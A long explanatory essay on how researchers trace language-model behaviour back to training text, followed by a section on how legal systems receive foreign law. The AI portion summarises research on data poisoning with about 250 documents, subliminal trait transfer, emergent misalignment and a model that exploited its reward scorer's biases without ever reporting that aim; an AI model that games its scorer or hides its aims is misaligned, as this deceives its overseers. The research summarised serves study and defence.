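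The skill did not transfer automatically. Training on users' suggestions alone lowered the model's score for web search results from 0.72 to 0.53. Even the full training, which covered four types of information, barely helped with notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Teaching a model to acknowledge an influence in its written reasoning did not help the user either. One such model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answer.

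Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. A model could learn that certain questions tend to make it follow suggestions without having access to how it produced a particular answer. That lack of access may not matter to a user who only wants an accurate label.

The labels were easy to produce because the researchers could delete a suggestion and ask the model again. To label a training text in the same way, they would have to train another model without that text. Other methods can estimate the text's influence from outside the model, but they need access to the training corpus.

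### Knowing the habit but not its source

Some of the most direct evidence of introspection comes from concept injection. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activations for a known concept to those of a running Claude model and checked whether the model reported the concept. According to Šekrst, the Opus models reported it about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false reports. Afendulev and colleagues describe a related test in which Lindsey wrote part of Claude's answer himself. Injecting a concept beforehand made Claude more likely to accept those words as intended.

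This is evidence that a model can sometimes detect its current state. But an injected concept is active while the model answers, and a training text has only left small changes in the weights. A model might detect that the idea of a host is active and still be unable to identify which training pages linked hosts with waiting.

Shenoy and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested nine models that had been trained on encrypted examples to comply with encrypted harmful requests. For seven of the nine, at least one summary of the answers the model gave with the adapter correctly identified the missing refusals, but the answers never mentioned the encryption. The researchers point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write.

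Another model had learned to exploit the biases of the program that scores answers in reinforcement learning. It named 16 of its 52 biased behaviours with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported trying to please the scorer, the aim that connected these behaviours, and it did not identify the documents that had taught it that aim.

Shenoy and colleagues labelled each copy with its behaviour. If researchers also labelled each copy with the dataset that produced the behaviour, an adapter might learn to name that dataset, provided that different datasets change the weights in different ways.

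A language model cannot distinguish between sources of training text that would produce the same weights. For example, text from seven independent authors and text from one author copied many times can produce the same weights. The model will then give any particular account of its training with the same probability in both cases, however well it can introspect.

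## How researchers trace behaviour back to training text

Researchers who have a model's training corpus can change the text, train the model again and check whether its behaviour changes, which the model itself cannot do. Training data attribution is the general term for methods that estimate which training texts caused an output or a behaviour. Retraining gives the most direct answer, but it takes so much computation that most methods estimate its result or check something simpler, such as whether the corpus contains the same words as the output.

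### Retraining without a text

To find out what the Manila teacher's essay contributed to a model, a researcher needs the corpus, the training software and enough computing power to train the model again. She trains one model with the essay and one without it, then compares a measured output f, such as the probability of "wait" after "a guest must":

effect of removal = f(model trained without the essay) − f(model trained with it)

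*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that testing every text by leaving it out and retraining the model takes one training run per text. Tice and colleagues spent about $35,000 on each of their models. At that price, testing all 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix this way would cost about $110 trillion.

Chance also affects training, through the random starting weights and the order of the text. Two models trained on the same text may differ by more than the effect of one essay, so the researcher would need many runs with the essay and many without it.

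Redundancy would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. Suppose again that seven of ten sentences continue "a guest must" with "wait", so that an ideal model gives "wait" a probability of 0.7. Removing one of the seven lowers the probability to 6/9, a change of −0.033. Seven such changes add up to −0.23, but removing all seven sentences lowers the probability to zero, a change of −0.7. If 7,000 sentences out of 10,000 said "wait", removing one would change the probability by only −0.00003. Removing any one page can therefore have a negligible effect on a norm that the pages together produced. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also warn that the scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of the group.

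For this reason, researchers usually retrain a model without a whole class of text, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI and O'Brien and colleagues did with text about biology. This measures the effect of the class as a whole, but not how much each document in it contributed.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of a text without retraining. It needs the finished weights, the text and a measured output, and it predicts how the output would change if the text counted slightly more in training:

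influence of text z on output f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how quickly the loss on the text changes as each weight changes, and ∇f does the same for the measured output. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how quickly its slopes change as the weights move. Where the curvature is strong, the rest of the corpus constrains the weights more, so a single text moves them less. The result is a score for each text, which is positive if giving the text more weight in training would raise the output. Removing one of n texts changes its weight in training by −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is the score times −1/n.

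The numbers 2, 4 and 9 make a small example. Let a model have a single weight, θ, and let the loss on each number be ½(number − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 5. If the measured output is θ itself, its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. Therefore

influence of 9 = −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4

predicted effect of removing 9 = −1/3 × 4 = −1.33

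Removing 9 actually moves the mean from 5 to 3, a change of −2. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature from all three numbers, although only two remain after the removal. For the mean of n numbers, it predicts (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a thousand numbers its prediction would be only 0.1% too small.

In a language model, larger errors come from the derivation's assumption that training has reached a unique lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would also have 49 billion billion entries. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 50 billion weights using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each with much smaller tables. But the method still has to compute a gradient for every text. Ranking a whole pretraining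 corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, according to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024).

### Matching the model's words

A much cheaper method searches the corpus for the words of the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's models. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the midtraining and post-training text. It works in five steps:

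1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus. An index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the software can look up a phrase without scanning all the documents.
2. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, yields 23 stretches.
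3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The user gets the answer with the matching stretches highlighted, next to a list of documents, after about 4.5 seconds.

A matching document may have nothing to do with why the model gave the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. For a common phrase such as "wait for the host", OLMoTrace would show ten random pages that contain it. It would miss pages that teach the same custom in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this problem in computer code. When variables and functions had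 been renamed, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer passages first, because every new name interrupted the match.

### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

OLMoTrace works only with a corpus that its user can search, and the disclosure laws in Europe and California require only summaries. When the corpus is not available, researchers can use membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its corpus. The researcher needs the text, the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, and comparison texts that were not in the corpus. The simplest test calculates the model's average loss on the text and classifies the text as part of the corpus if the loss is below a threshold. The researcher uses the comparison texts to set the threshold, for example at a level that would misclassify 1% of them.

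A low loss on a text may only mean that the text is easy to predict. Better tests therefore compare the model's loss with that of a reference model that never trained on the text, much as Morris and colleagues do when they measure memorisation.

For ordinary pretraining text, that advantage is usually too small to detect. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that common tests did barely better than guessing on most text from the Pile, for models with up to 12 billion weights. They also found that some earlier tests had succeeded partly by detecting dates, because the comparison texts were newer than the training texts. Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison for memorisation depends on well-chosen controls for the same reason.

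A "no" for the teacher's essay would mean little, and a "yes" could come from the travel site's copy, which contains the same words. Even a correct "yes" would not show that the essay affected what the model tells guests.

### What tracing has found about behaviour

Early work on influence suggested that models learn facts and skills from different kinds of text. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pieces of pretraining text for their influence on two Cohere models. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 questions in simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

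The answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential pieces of text 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never did, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. Text that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, and the top-ranked text often explained the method in words or code. The models seemed to have learned a general procedure from many texts, without depending much on any one of them.

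Waiting for the host is probably more like a procedure than a fact, because it applies to many situations and many texts demonstrate it. If so, a search for its source would find many pages, each with a small influence. This is a guess based on results from school mathematics, and the sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens.

Matlin and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million weights back to its training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected common function words and stray tokens in harmless pages as well as toxic passages. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead, and penalised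 about 2% of them during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models with up to a billion weights.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace something like bad character. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features, to find the features that had become more active. One feature in Gemma 3 27B normally activates on requests for an "evil" assistant. Strengthening it in a copy of the model without the harmful training made 62% of the answers misaligned.

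The team next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. Fan website pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blog posts came near the top. Fine-tuning models on these documents mostly made the models incoherent, even after Llama 3.1 8B had written a matching question for each document and GPT-4o mini had tidied the text. Fine-tuning worked better on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents. Up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were then misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the starting documents were random.

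Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may give the assistant a character the model already learned in pretraining. Their ranking fits this idea but cannot confirm it, because a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The documents also came from the Allen Institute's web text, not the four models' own training text, which the developers have not published. Pretraining models with and without such documents would test the idea directly, but the team could not afford to do this.

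Researchers can also vary how the training text is written instead of studying individual documents. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that text with explicit moral judgements changed a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios did. If manners work the same way, an essay that says it is rude to start eating before everyone is served may influence a model more than a novel whose characters wait.

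### How far to trust the estimates

An influence score is a prediction, and researchers can check it by changing the training data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the fine-tuning examples of four open models for their influence on whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then changed the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest scores, by deleting them, counting them twice or rewriting their answers, and retrained the models.

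Rewriting the answers in the examples had strong effects in the intended direction, while deleting or doubling the examples had weak and unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of what the influence scores predicted. The team then repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the test scores of a model with 7 billion weights on one test, where higher is safer and the unmodified model scored 0.792. The selected examples are the ones most helpful for refusal according to their influence scores.

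| Change to the examples | Selected by influence | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Counted twice | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Counting the supposedly helpful examples twice should have raised the score but did not. The influence scores did help to choose which examples to rewrite as refusals. When examples were rewritten to comply instead, random ones did nearly as much damage on this test as those selected by influence score, although the selected ones did more damage on three of four similar tests.

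Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can be good places to intervene even when reweighting them achieves little. This result is discouraging for tracing, because a high score for a text does not establish that the model would behave differently without it, which is usually what people asking about a source want to know.

Some newer methods follow the recorded steps of training instead of relying only on the finished weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked these methods' estimates by retraining models with one example left out of one step. They attribute the errors to three sources: a formula that does not match the actual training procedure, the approximations that make the calculation practical, and small hardware effects such as rounding.

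The biggest mismatch was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing formulas assume a simple rule, but most developers use AdamW, which carries over information from earlier steps and scales the change to each weight separately. The table shows how well the estimates ranked the examples before and after the team corrected this mismatch, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The learning rate controls the size of each training step.

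| Model | Learning rate | Usual formula | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction improved the estimates every time, but they remained poor for Llama at the higher learning rate. In small image models, the error also grew with the amount of training after the example. Pretraining usually uses larger steps and runs far longer, so these methods are probably least reliable for text from early in pretraining.

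Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Yu and colleagues who studied moral foundations) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that redundancy also makes it harder to trace facts to their sources. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When fifty differently worded documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of the true sources appeared in TRAK's top fifty. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts contained unusual words.

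Part of the explanation lies in the training loss. If a model gives a token probability p, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log [p / (1 − p)]

When the model predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, the token's loss gradient is therefore only a hundredth of the gradient on the right. The words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. The researchers replaced the loss with the one on the right, called negative log-odds, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of true sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

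The improvement also held up on an outside test with real facts. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining the model lowered its accuracy by 46% when the ranking used both changes, compared with 30% without them. But a norm such as waiting for the host is especially hard to trace. Thousands of pages express it, few of them use unusual words, and the evidence may be how a scene turns out, which no short run of tokens states.

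### Influences that the text does not reveal

Sometimes a reader with the complete corpus and a perfect ranking of its documents would still be unable to tell why the model behaves as it does. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

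Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, or nearly the same. A short calculation shows why this matters when the teacher acquired its trait through fine-tuning. Let Δ be the small change that fine-tuning made to the shared starting weights, and let J list how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

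step = η JᵀJΔ

The product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the weights that give the teacher its trait, whatever the text is about. If the student started from different weights, adding Δ to them would not produce the same trait, and the argument would fail.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model through small adapters. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so its explanation may not apply to the results that Cloud and colleagues got with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that leanings passed from larger models to smaller ones through answers to mathematics questions. The smaller models cannot share the larger models' starting weights,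 so the leanings probably passed through cues in the written answers.

A researcher could read every number in the student model's training text without finding the cause of its preference for cats. Text matching would find nothing about cats. An influence function might give the number sequences high scores, but the researcher could not confirm those scores by reading the sequences. The researcher would need to know which model wrote the numbers and under what prompt, and a corpus may not record that.

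Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 documents could implant a behaviour in models of different sizes. In the Olmo 3 mix, 250 documents would be one in every 12.6 million web documents. Someone who read a million of those web documents at random would have about an 8% chance of finding at least one of the 250. How often a norm appears in a corpus is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model could have learned it there.

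### A model that can search its own corpus

Suppose a developer gives an assistant a tool for searching its published training corpus, and a user asks why guests must wait for the host. The assistant could check whether the exact sentence it wrote appears in the corpus, how many documents contain it and, if the corpus kept web addresses, which sites they came from. It could compare pages containing advice to wait with pages containing advice to eat without waiting. It could also correct some false claims about itself, for example by withdrawing a claim that it drew on etiquette books if a complete list of its sources included none.

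Even when researchers search training text for facts, they need to check the matches. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) indexed the 97 million documents of an educational web corpus used to train small open models called nanochat, then searched them for the answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. For 73.9% of the questions, at least one of the top 100 documents contained the answer's words. A language model then discarded coincidental matches, which lowered the figure to 66.2%. One discarded page mentioned Rihanna, the expected answer to a question about a Justin Bieber song, but was about Icelandic musicians.

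The remaining matches predicted which questions the models answered correctly. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights correctly answered about 20% of the questions with a supporting document and 0.8% of those without one. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. This is good evidence that the models learned many of the facts from the corpus, but it does not identify which page any particular fact came from.

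If the assistant searched its training text for a norm, it would have no fixed answer to look for. It could miss a story that shows the custom without stating it, such as one in which a hungry guest waits and nobody comments, so an empty result would not prove that the corpus lacked the custom. It could not count independent authors if the pipeline had deleted bylines and duplicates. It also could not tell from the search results which of a thousand similar pages had affected its weights, or whether it would give the same advice without those pages.

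To answer that last question, the assistant would have to estimate the influence of the relevant pages or train copies of itself without them. It could do this with enough computing power and access to its own weights. A human researcher with the same access would get the same results, because neither the search nor the experiments depend on the assistant's reports about itself.

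## How a legal system takes over law made elsewhere

Courts also apply norms that other people worked out long ago, often in another country. But a judge usually has to name the source of a rule and explain why it has authority in her court.

Suppose a thief takes a traveller's coat from a room at an inn in Richmond, Virginia, in 1780, and the traveller sues the innkeeper. No local statute covers the case, so the traveller's lawyer cites an English decision from 1584. Virginia is at war with Britain, and the judge must first decide whether an English decision counts as law there.

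### Precedent

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must follow or take into account. In England and in countries that took over its law, much of the law consists of such decisions rather than statutes. Lawyers call this body of decisions the common law.

A precedent is binding if a judge must follow it even when she thinks it is wrong, usually because a higher court in the same legal system set it. It is persuasive if she can choose to follow it because its reasoning is good. Decisions from lower courts and from other countries are persuasive at most.

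Even in a binding precedent, only the reasoning the court needed to reach its result binds later judges. In *Calye's Case* (1584), a guest asked an innkeeper to put his horse out to pasture, where a thief took it. The court held that the innkeeper did not have to pay, but added that an innkeeper is liable for goods stolen inside the inn. By modern standards that remark was only persuasive, because nothing had been stolen from inside. Later courts adopted it anyway, and it became an established rule.

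A judge can also avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, which means showing that the facts differ in a way that matters. If the traveller had left his coat at a friend's house, the innkeeper's lawyer could distinguish the cases about goods inside an inn.

An English decision has force only within the English legal system. Another country's courts treat English law as their own only after that country has taken it over, a process lawyers call reception.

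### Settled and conquered colonies

William Blackstone set out the traditional English theory in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, which began to appear in 1765. If English subjects settled an uninhabited country, English law applied there immediately, as far as it suited a young colony. If the Crown conquered a country or gained it by treaty, the existing law stayed in force until the king changed it. Blackstone made an exception for local laws that he considered contrary to the law of God.

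Much depended on which land counted as uninhabited. British officials classed Australia as settled on the false premise that its land belonged to nobody. Australia's highest court rejected that premise in 1992. Blackstone classed most of the American colonies as conquered, because the English had driven out the inhabitants or made treaties with them. He concluded that the common law had no authority of its own there. In 1774, however, the First Continental Congress resolved that the colonists were entitled to the common law and to the English statutes that existed when the colonies began.

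Practice in conquered territories also departed from the theory. *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei, 2006) describes how British rulers in India left family and inheritance disputes to Hindu and Muslim law. In other disputes, their courts were supposed to follow "justice, good conscience and equity" unless a specific enactment applied. According to Graziadei, this vague phrase hid the fact that English law was taking over most other fields during the nineteenth century.

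### The parts of a reception statute

A new state can avoid arguments about how foreign law came to apply there by passing a reception statute, which adopts a body of that law. Virginia's revolutionary convention did this on 3 July 1776 (*Reception Provisions of Virginia and Kentucky*). Nigeria, which became independent in 1960, kept a similar colonial rule in section 32 of its *Interpretation Act* (1964). Both provisions have the same four parts.

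| Part | Virginia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Source | English common law, acts of Parliament "made in aid of the common law", and the colony's own acts | English common law, equity and "statutes of general application" |
| Cut-off date | Acts of Parliament from before the fourth year of James I | Statutes in force in England on 1 January 1900 |
| Local limit | Acts "of a general nature, not local to that kingdom" | Only as far as "local circumstances shall permit" |
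| Later change | Until the colony's legislature alters the law | Except where federal law provides otherwise |

(Equity is a second body of English judge-made law, which supplied remedies that the common law courts did not offer.)

The ordinance settles the first question in the Richmond case. It made the common law of England "the rule of decision", so the traveller can rely on the English rule about innkeepers, as long as that rule is consistent with the convention's own enactments.

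James I's fourth year on the English throne began in March 1606, and he granted the first charter for Virginia that April. The date therefore fits the theory that settlers brought the law of their time with them. Both provisions apply the date to the statutes and set none for the common law. This would have seemed less odd to lawyers in 1776 than it does now, because they commonly held that judges discovered the common law rather than made it. A decision from 1750 could therefore be good evidence of what the law had been in 1606.

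A cut-off date also keeps out later repeals. Parliament abolished trial by combat only in 1819, so some people have argued that a Virginian could in theory still demand it in the old kinds of lawsuit that allowed it.

The innkeeper's rule shows how much the choice of date can matter. In 1863 Parliament capped an innkeeper's liability for most guests' property at £30. The cap came too late for Virginia but well before Nigeria's cut-off date. If a Nigerian court accepts the act of 1863 as a statute of general application on a federal matter, the cap applies until Nigeria changes it, even though Parliament replaced the act in England in 1956. (Section 32 covers only subjects on which the federal legislature can make law.)

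Virginia's local limit concerns the English statute itself, and would exclude an act about a particular English town. Nigeria's also concerns conditions in Nigeria, so a court could reject a general act because it presupposed something Nigeria lacked. Section 32 separately allows changes of names, courts, officers and currency as long as they do not affect the substance.

Neither legislature listed the statutes it was adopting, so judges had to work out which ones qualified. In the Nigerian case *Attorney-General v. John Holt* (1910), Chief Justice Osborne suggested a rough test. A judge should ask which English courts applied an act and to which classes of people. If all the civil or all the criminal courts applied it to everyone, it was probably a statute of general application.

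A state can also take over law that another state had itself taken over. Kentucky separated from Virginia in 1792, and its constitution keeps the general laws that were in force in Virginia on 1 June of that year, unless they conflict with Kentucky's constitution or statutes. An English act from 1500 could therefore become law in Kentucky by way of Virginia. If Virginia repealed the act in 1793, the repeal would not affect Kentucky.

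Other American states chose other dates. New York's constitution of 1777 used 19 April 1775, the day of the first battles of the Revolutionary War. Graziadei gives the usual dates as 1507 (apparently a misprint for 1607, the year of the Jamestown settlement), 1620 and 1776. English decisions made after a state's chosen date can still persuade its judges but don't bind them.

### Justinian's Digest

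Medieval Europe took over Roman law without a statute adopting it, and worked from a text that earlier lawyers had cut and altered. In 530 the emperor Justinian, who ruled from Constantinople, ordered a commission to condense the writings of the Roman jurists, legal experts mostly from the first three centuries AD whose opinions carried authority in court. By Justinian's account, the commission cut nearly 2,000 books, three million lines in all, to about 150,000 lines. He published the result in 533 as the Digest.

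The commission headed each extract with the name of its author, the title of the work and usually the number of the book within it. In 1889 the German scholar Otto Lenel used these headings to put the surviving pieces of each lost work back into their probable order.

The record is otherwise poor. Justinian told the commissioners to correct and update the texts, and they did not mark their changes. A sentence under the jurist Ulpian's name may therefore differ from what he wrote. Justinian also forbade lawyers to cite the old books, so copyists had little reason to reproduce them, and most have disappeared.

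Scholars have searched for the commissioners' alterations, called interpolations, since the sixteenth century, most intensely in the decades around 1900. One clue is an anachronism. Classical jurists often discussed *mancipatio*, a ceremony with scales and witnesses for transferring ownership of land, slaves and some animals. The ceremony was obsolete by Justinian's time, so the commissioners tended to replace it with simple delivery in the jurists' texts. Scholars also looked for Latin words and constructions that seemed too late for the supposed author.

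The best evidence of what Justinian's lawyers changed is an independent copy of a text they used. In 1816 Barthold Georg Niebuhr found a nearly complete textbook by the jurist Gaius in Verona, beneath later writing, and scholars could compare it with what Justinian's lawyers had taken from it. Few other classical legal works survive in independent copies. Without one, scholars can't be sure whether an awkward phrase came from Justinian's lawyers, the jurist himself or a careless copyist, and later scholars concluded that many of the accusations of interpolation had gone too far.

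Teachers at Bologna revived the study of Justinian's texts around 1070. Graziadei stresses that no government had put these texts into force. Universities taught Roman law as an ideal, and their graduates applied it as judges, advocates and officials. The Holy Roman Emperor gave the law political backing only later. Most of these lawyers had little interest in recovering the texts' original meaning and freely reinterpreted them to suit the problems of their own day.

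The reception of Roman law was never complete. Church law, feudal law, merchants' law and local custom still applied alongside it, although lawyers trained in Roman law influenced these too. Roman law had much less effect in England, where the royal courts already had their own legal profession, most of whose members had learned the law through practice rather than at a university. Historians often attribute the success of Roman law to its quality, but Paul Koschaker disputed this and argued that its reception was a historical necessity rather than a free choice.

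### Whether a rule survives the move

A legal transplant is the movement of a rule or body of law from one country to another. According to the German study *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und Transformation*, Otto Kahn-Freund and Alan Watson introduced the metaphor almost simultaneously in 1974. They disagreed about what makes a transplant possible.

Watson argues in *Legal Transplants* (1974; second edition 1993) that borrowing is the main source of legal change. He holds that lawyers copy rules from systems they know and respect, and that the rules can work in a society quite unlike the one that produced them. His evidence is historical texts that show who copied from whom. For example, he traced the arrangement of Blackstone's *Commentaries* to an outline that Dionysius Gothofredus (died 1622) made of Justinian's textbook, which had itself copied its structure from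 Gaius. Watson's thesis would be undermined if most legal changes followed changes in the society concerned and had no foreign model.

The survival of the French civil code of 1804 outside France is weak evidence for his view that a rule can flourish anywhere. Napoleon's armies took the code to much of Europe, and in Poland it applied in French, without a translation. Most countries kept the code or a revised version of it after Napoleon's defeat. But Graziadei points out that much of it rested on a legal heritage that these countries already shared. Many of them also dropped parts they disliked, such as the articles on divorce.

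Graziadei gives another example of a borrowed law that kept the wrong name. Robert Torrens based South Australia's land registration system on a project by Ulrich Hübbe, a German immigrant who had modelled it on the practice of the Hanseatic cities, a group of German trading towns. Torrens claimed to have invented the system, and people in many countries still use the name "Torrens" for such systems. France later introduced versions of it in several of its African colonies, although its own registration system was very different.

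Kahn-Freund, a German-born labour lawyer in Britain, thought that some rules are much easier to transfer between countries than others. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), he compared the easy cases to fitting a carburettor in another car and the hard ones to a kidney transplant, which the patient's body may reject. He argued that the main obstacle was now political. In his view, a borrowed rule is likely to fail if it depends on a distribution of power, including the power of organised groups such as trade unions, that the new country does not have.

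Kahn-Freund's evidence would come from comparing how a rule fares in countries with different political arrangements. Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 drew on American labour law, met fierce resistance from unions and lasted only until 1974. Graziadei objects to explaining failed transplants by a lack of "fit", since a law may fail simply because people who would lose from it oppose it. This is a good objection to vague claims about national culture, but a weaker one to Kahn-Freund, who was asking specifically about organised opposition.

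*The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (Legrand, 1997) rejects the transplant metaphor. Legrand argues that a rule consists of words together with the meaning that a community of lawyers gives them. That meaning depends on the lawyers' history, training and assumptions, which are not copied with the words. At most, a country that copies a rule gets "a meaningless form of words". For Legrand, a list of matching statutes proves nothing, and the relevant evidence is how lawyers in each country understand and use the same text.

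Graziadei replies that this standard is impossible to meet. Even speakers of the same language misunderstand each other, several countries have laws with official versions in more than one language, and every legal culture already contains borrowed material. A rule can change as it moves and still keep something of the original. Watson accepted that a transplanted rule is not the same as it was in its original system. Much of his disagreement with Legrand is therefore about whether "the rule" means the text or its interpretation, which no case study can settle.

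In *Legal Irritants* (1998), Gunther Teubner argued that a foreign rule disturbs the existing law and the social arrangements connected with it, rather than settling in smoothly or failing to take hold. The law and the arrangements then both change in ways that are hard to predict. His example was the duty of good faith in contracts, which a European directive had brought from continental law into British consumer law. He expected the same words to produce new differences between Britain and Germany, because the two economies organise business relationships differently.

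If Teubner is right, both the rule and its surroundings should go through a series of changes after the rule arrives. A rule that stayed the same, or that nobody used, would be evidence against him. Lasse Schuldt (2023), who studied how Thailand took over corporate criminal liability from English law, adds that such changes do not happen spontaneously. In Thailand, Supreme Court decisions drove them.

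Evidence of this kind can mislead, as Article 1384 of the French civil code shows. The article made people liable for damage caused by things in their custody. From this brief text, French courts built a broad system of strict liability, under which a person can be liable without being at fault. Courts in Italy and the Netherlands, which had copied the code, did not. Graziadei notes that courts abroad often kept closer to the text than French courts did. Some of the difference arose because France changed its interpretation after others had copied the article. That part of the difference does not support Legrand's view that only the words of a law move between countries, because it does not show that the original meaning was lost.

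### The transplant effect

These arguments mostly rely on individual cases, but Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard used statistics from 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2003). They were responding to Rafael La Porta and colleagues, who had found that countries with English common law gave investors better legal protection than those with French or German law. Some economists concluded that poorer countries should import the common law. Berkowitz and colleagues suspected that how a country received its law mattered more than which law it received.

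They classed ten countries as origins because these had developed their formal law largely by themselves. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad. They called eleven of these "receptive" because they had adapted the law to local conditions or their people already knew its basic principles, and called the other 28 "unreceptive". Japan counted as receptive because its lawmakers compared French and German models for years and left room for local custom, while Colombia was classed as unreceptive because it copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly.

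The outcome was an index of "legality" for 1980–95. It combined survey ratings of the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. The best-fitting equation was

legality = 16.73 − 3.02 (if unreceptive) − 2.06 (if the law is French) + 4.27 (if an OECD member)

For Colombia, an unreceptive country with French-style law and no membership in the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the equation predicts 16.73 − 3.02 − 2.06 = 11.65. If Colombia had been receptive, the prediction would be 14.67. Berkowitz and colleagues call this gap of 3.02 the transplant effect. It is about 70% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries differ. Receptive countries did about as well as origin countries once the other factors were taken into account.

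They found only an indirect link between an unreceptive transplant and lower income, through weaker legal institutions, but it was large. They estimated that Colombia's income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785, instead of $1,400, if it had received its law in a receptive way. The effect on legality remained when they reclassified several disputed countries and when they used different ratings from 1997–98, where it was 87% of a standard deviation.

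The classification is still the study's weakest point, because the researchers judged whether each country had adapted its law enough while knowing how those countries had since turned out. They counted the United States as an origin, even though states such as Virginia had formally received English law, because American courts soon departed from it. Counting the United States as a receptive transplant did not change the main result. They also classified Hong Kong and Singapore as unreceptive, although foreign investors have long rated their courts highly.

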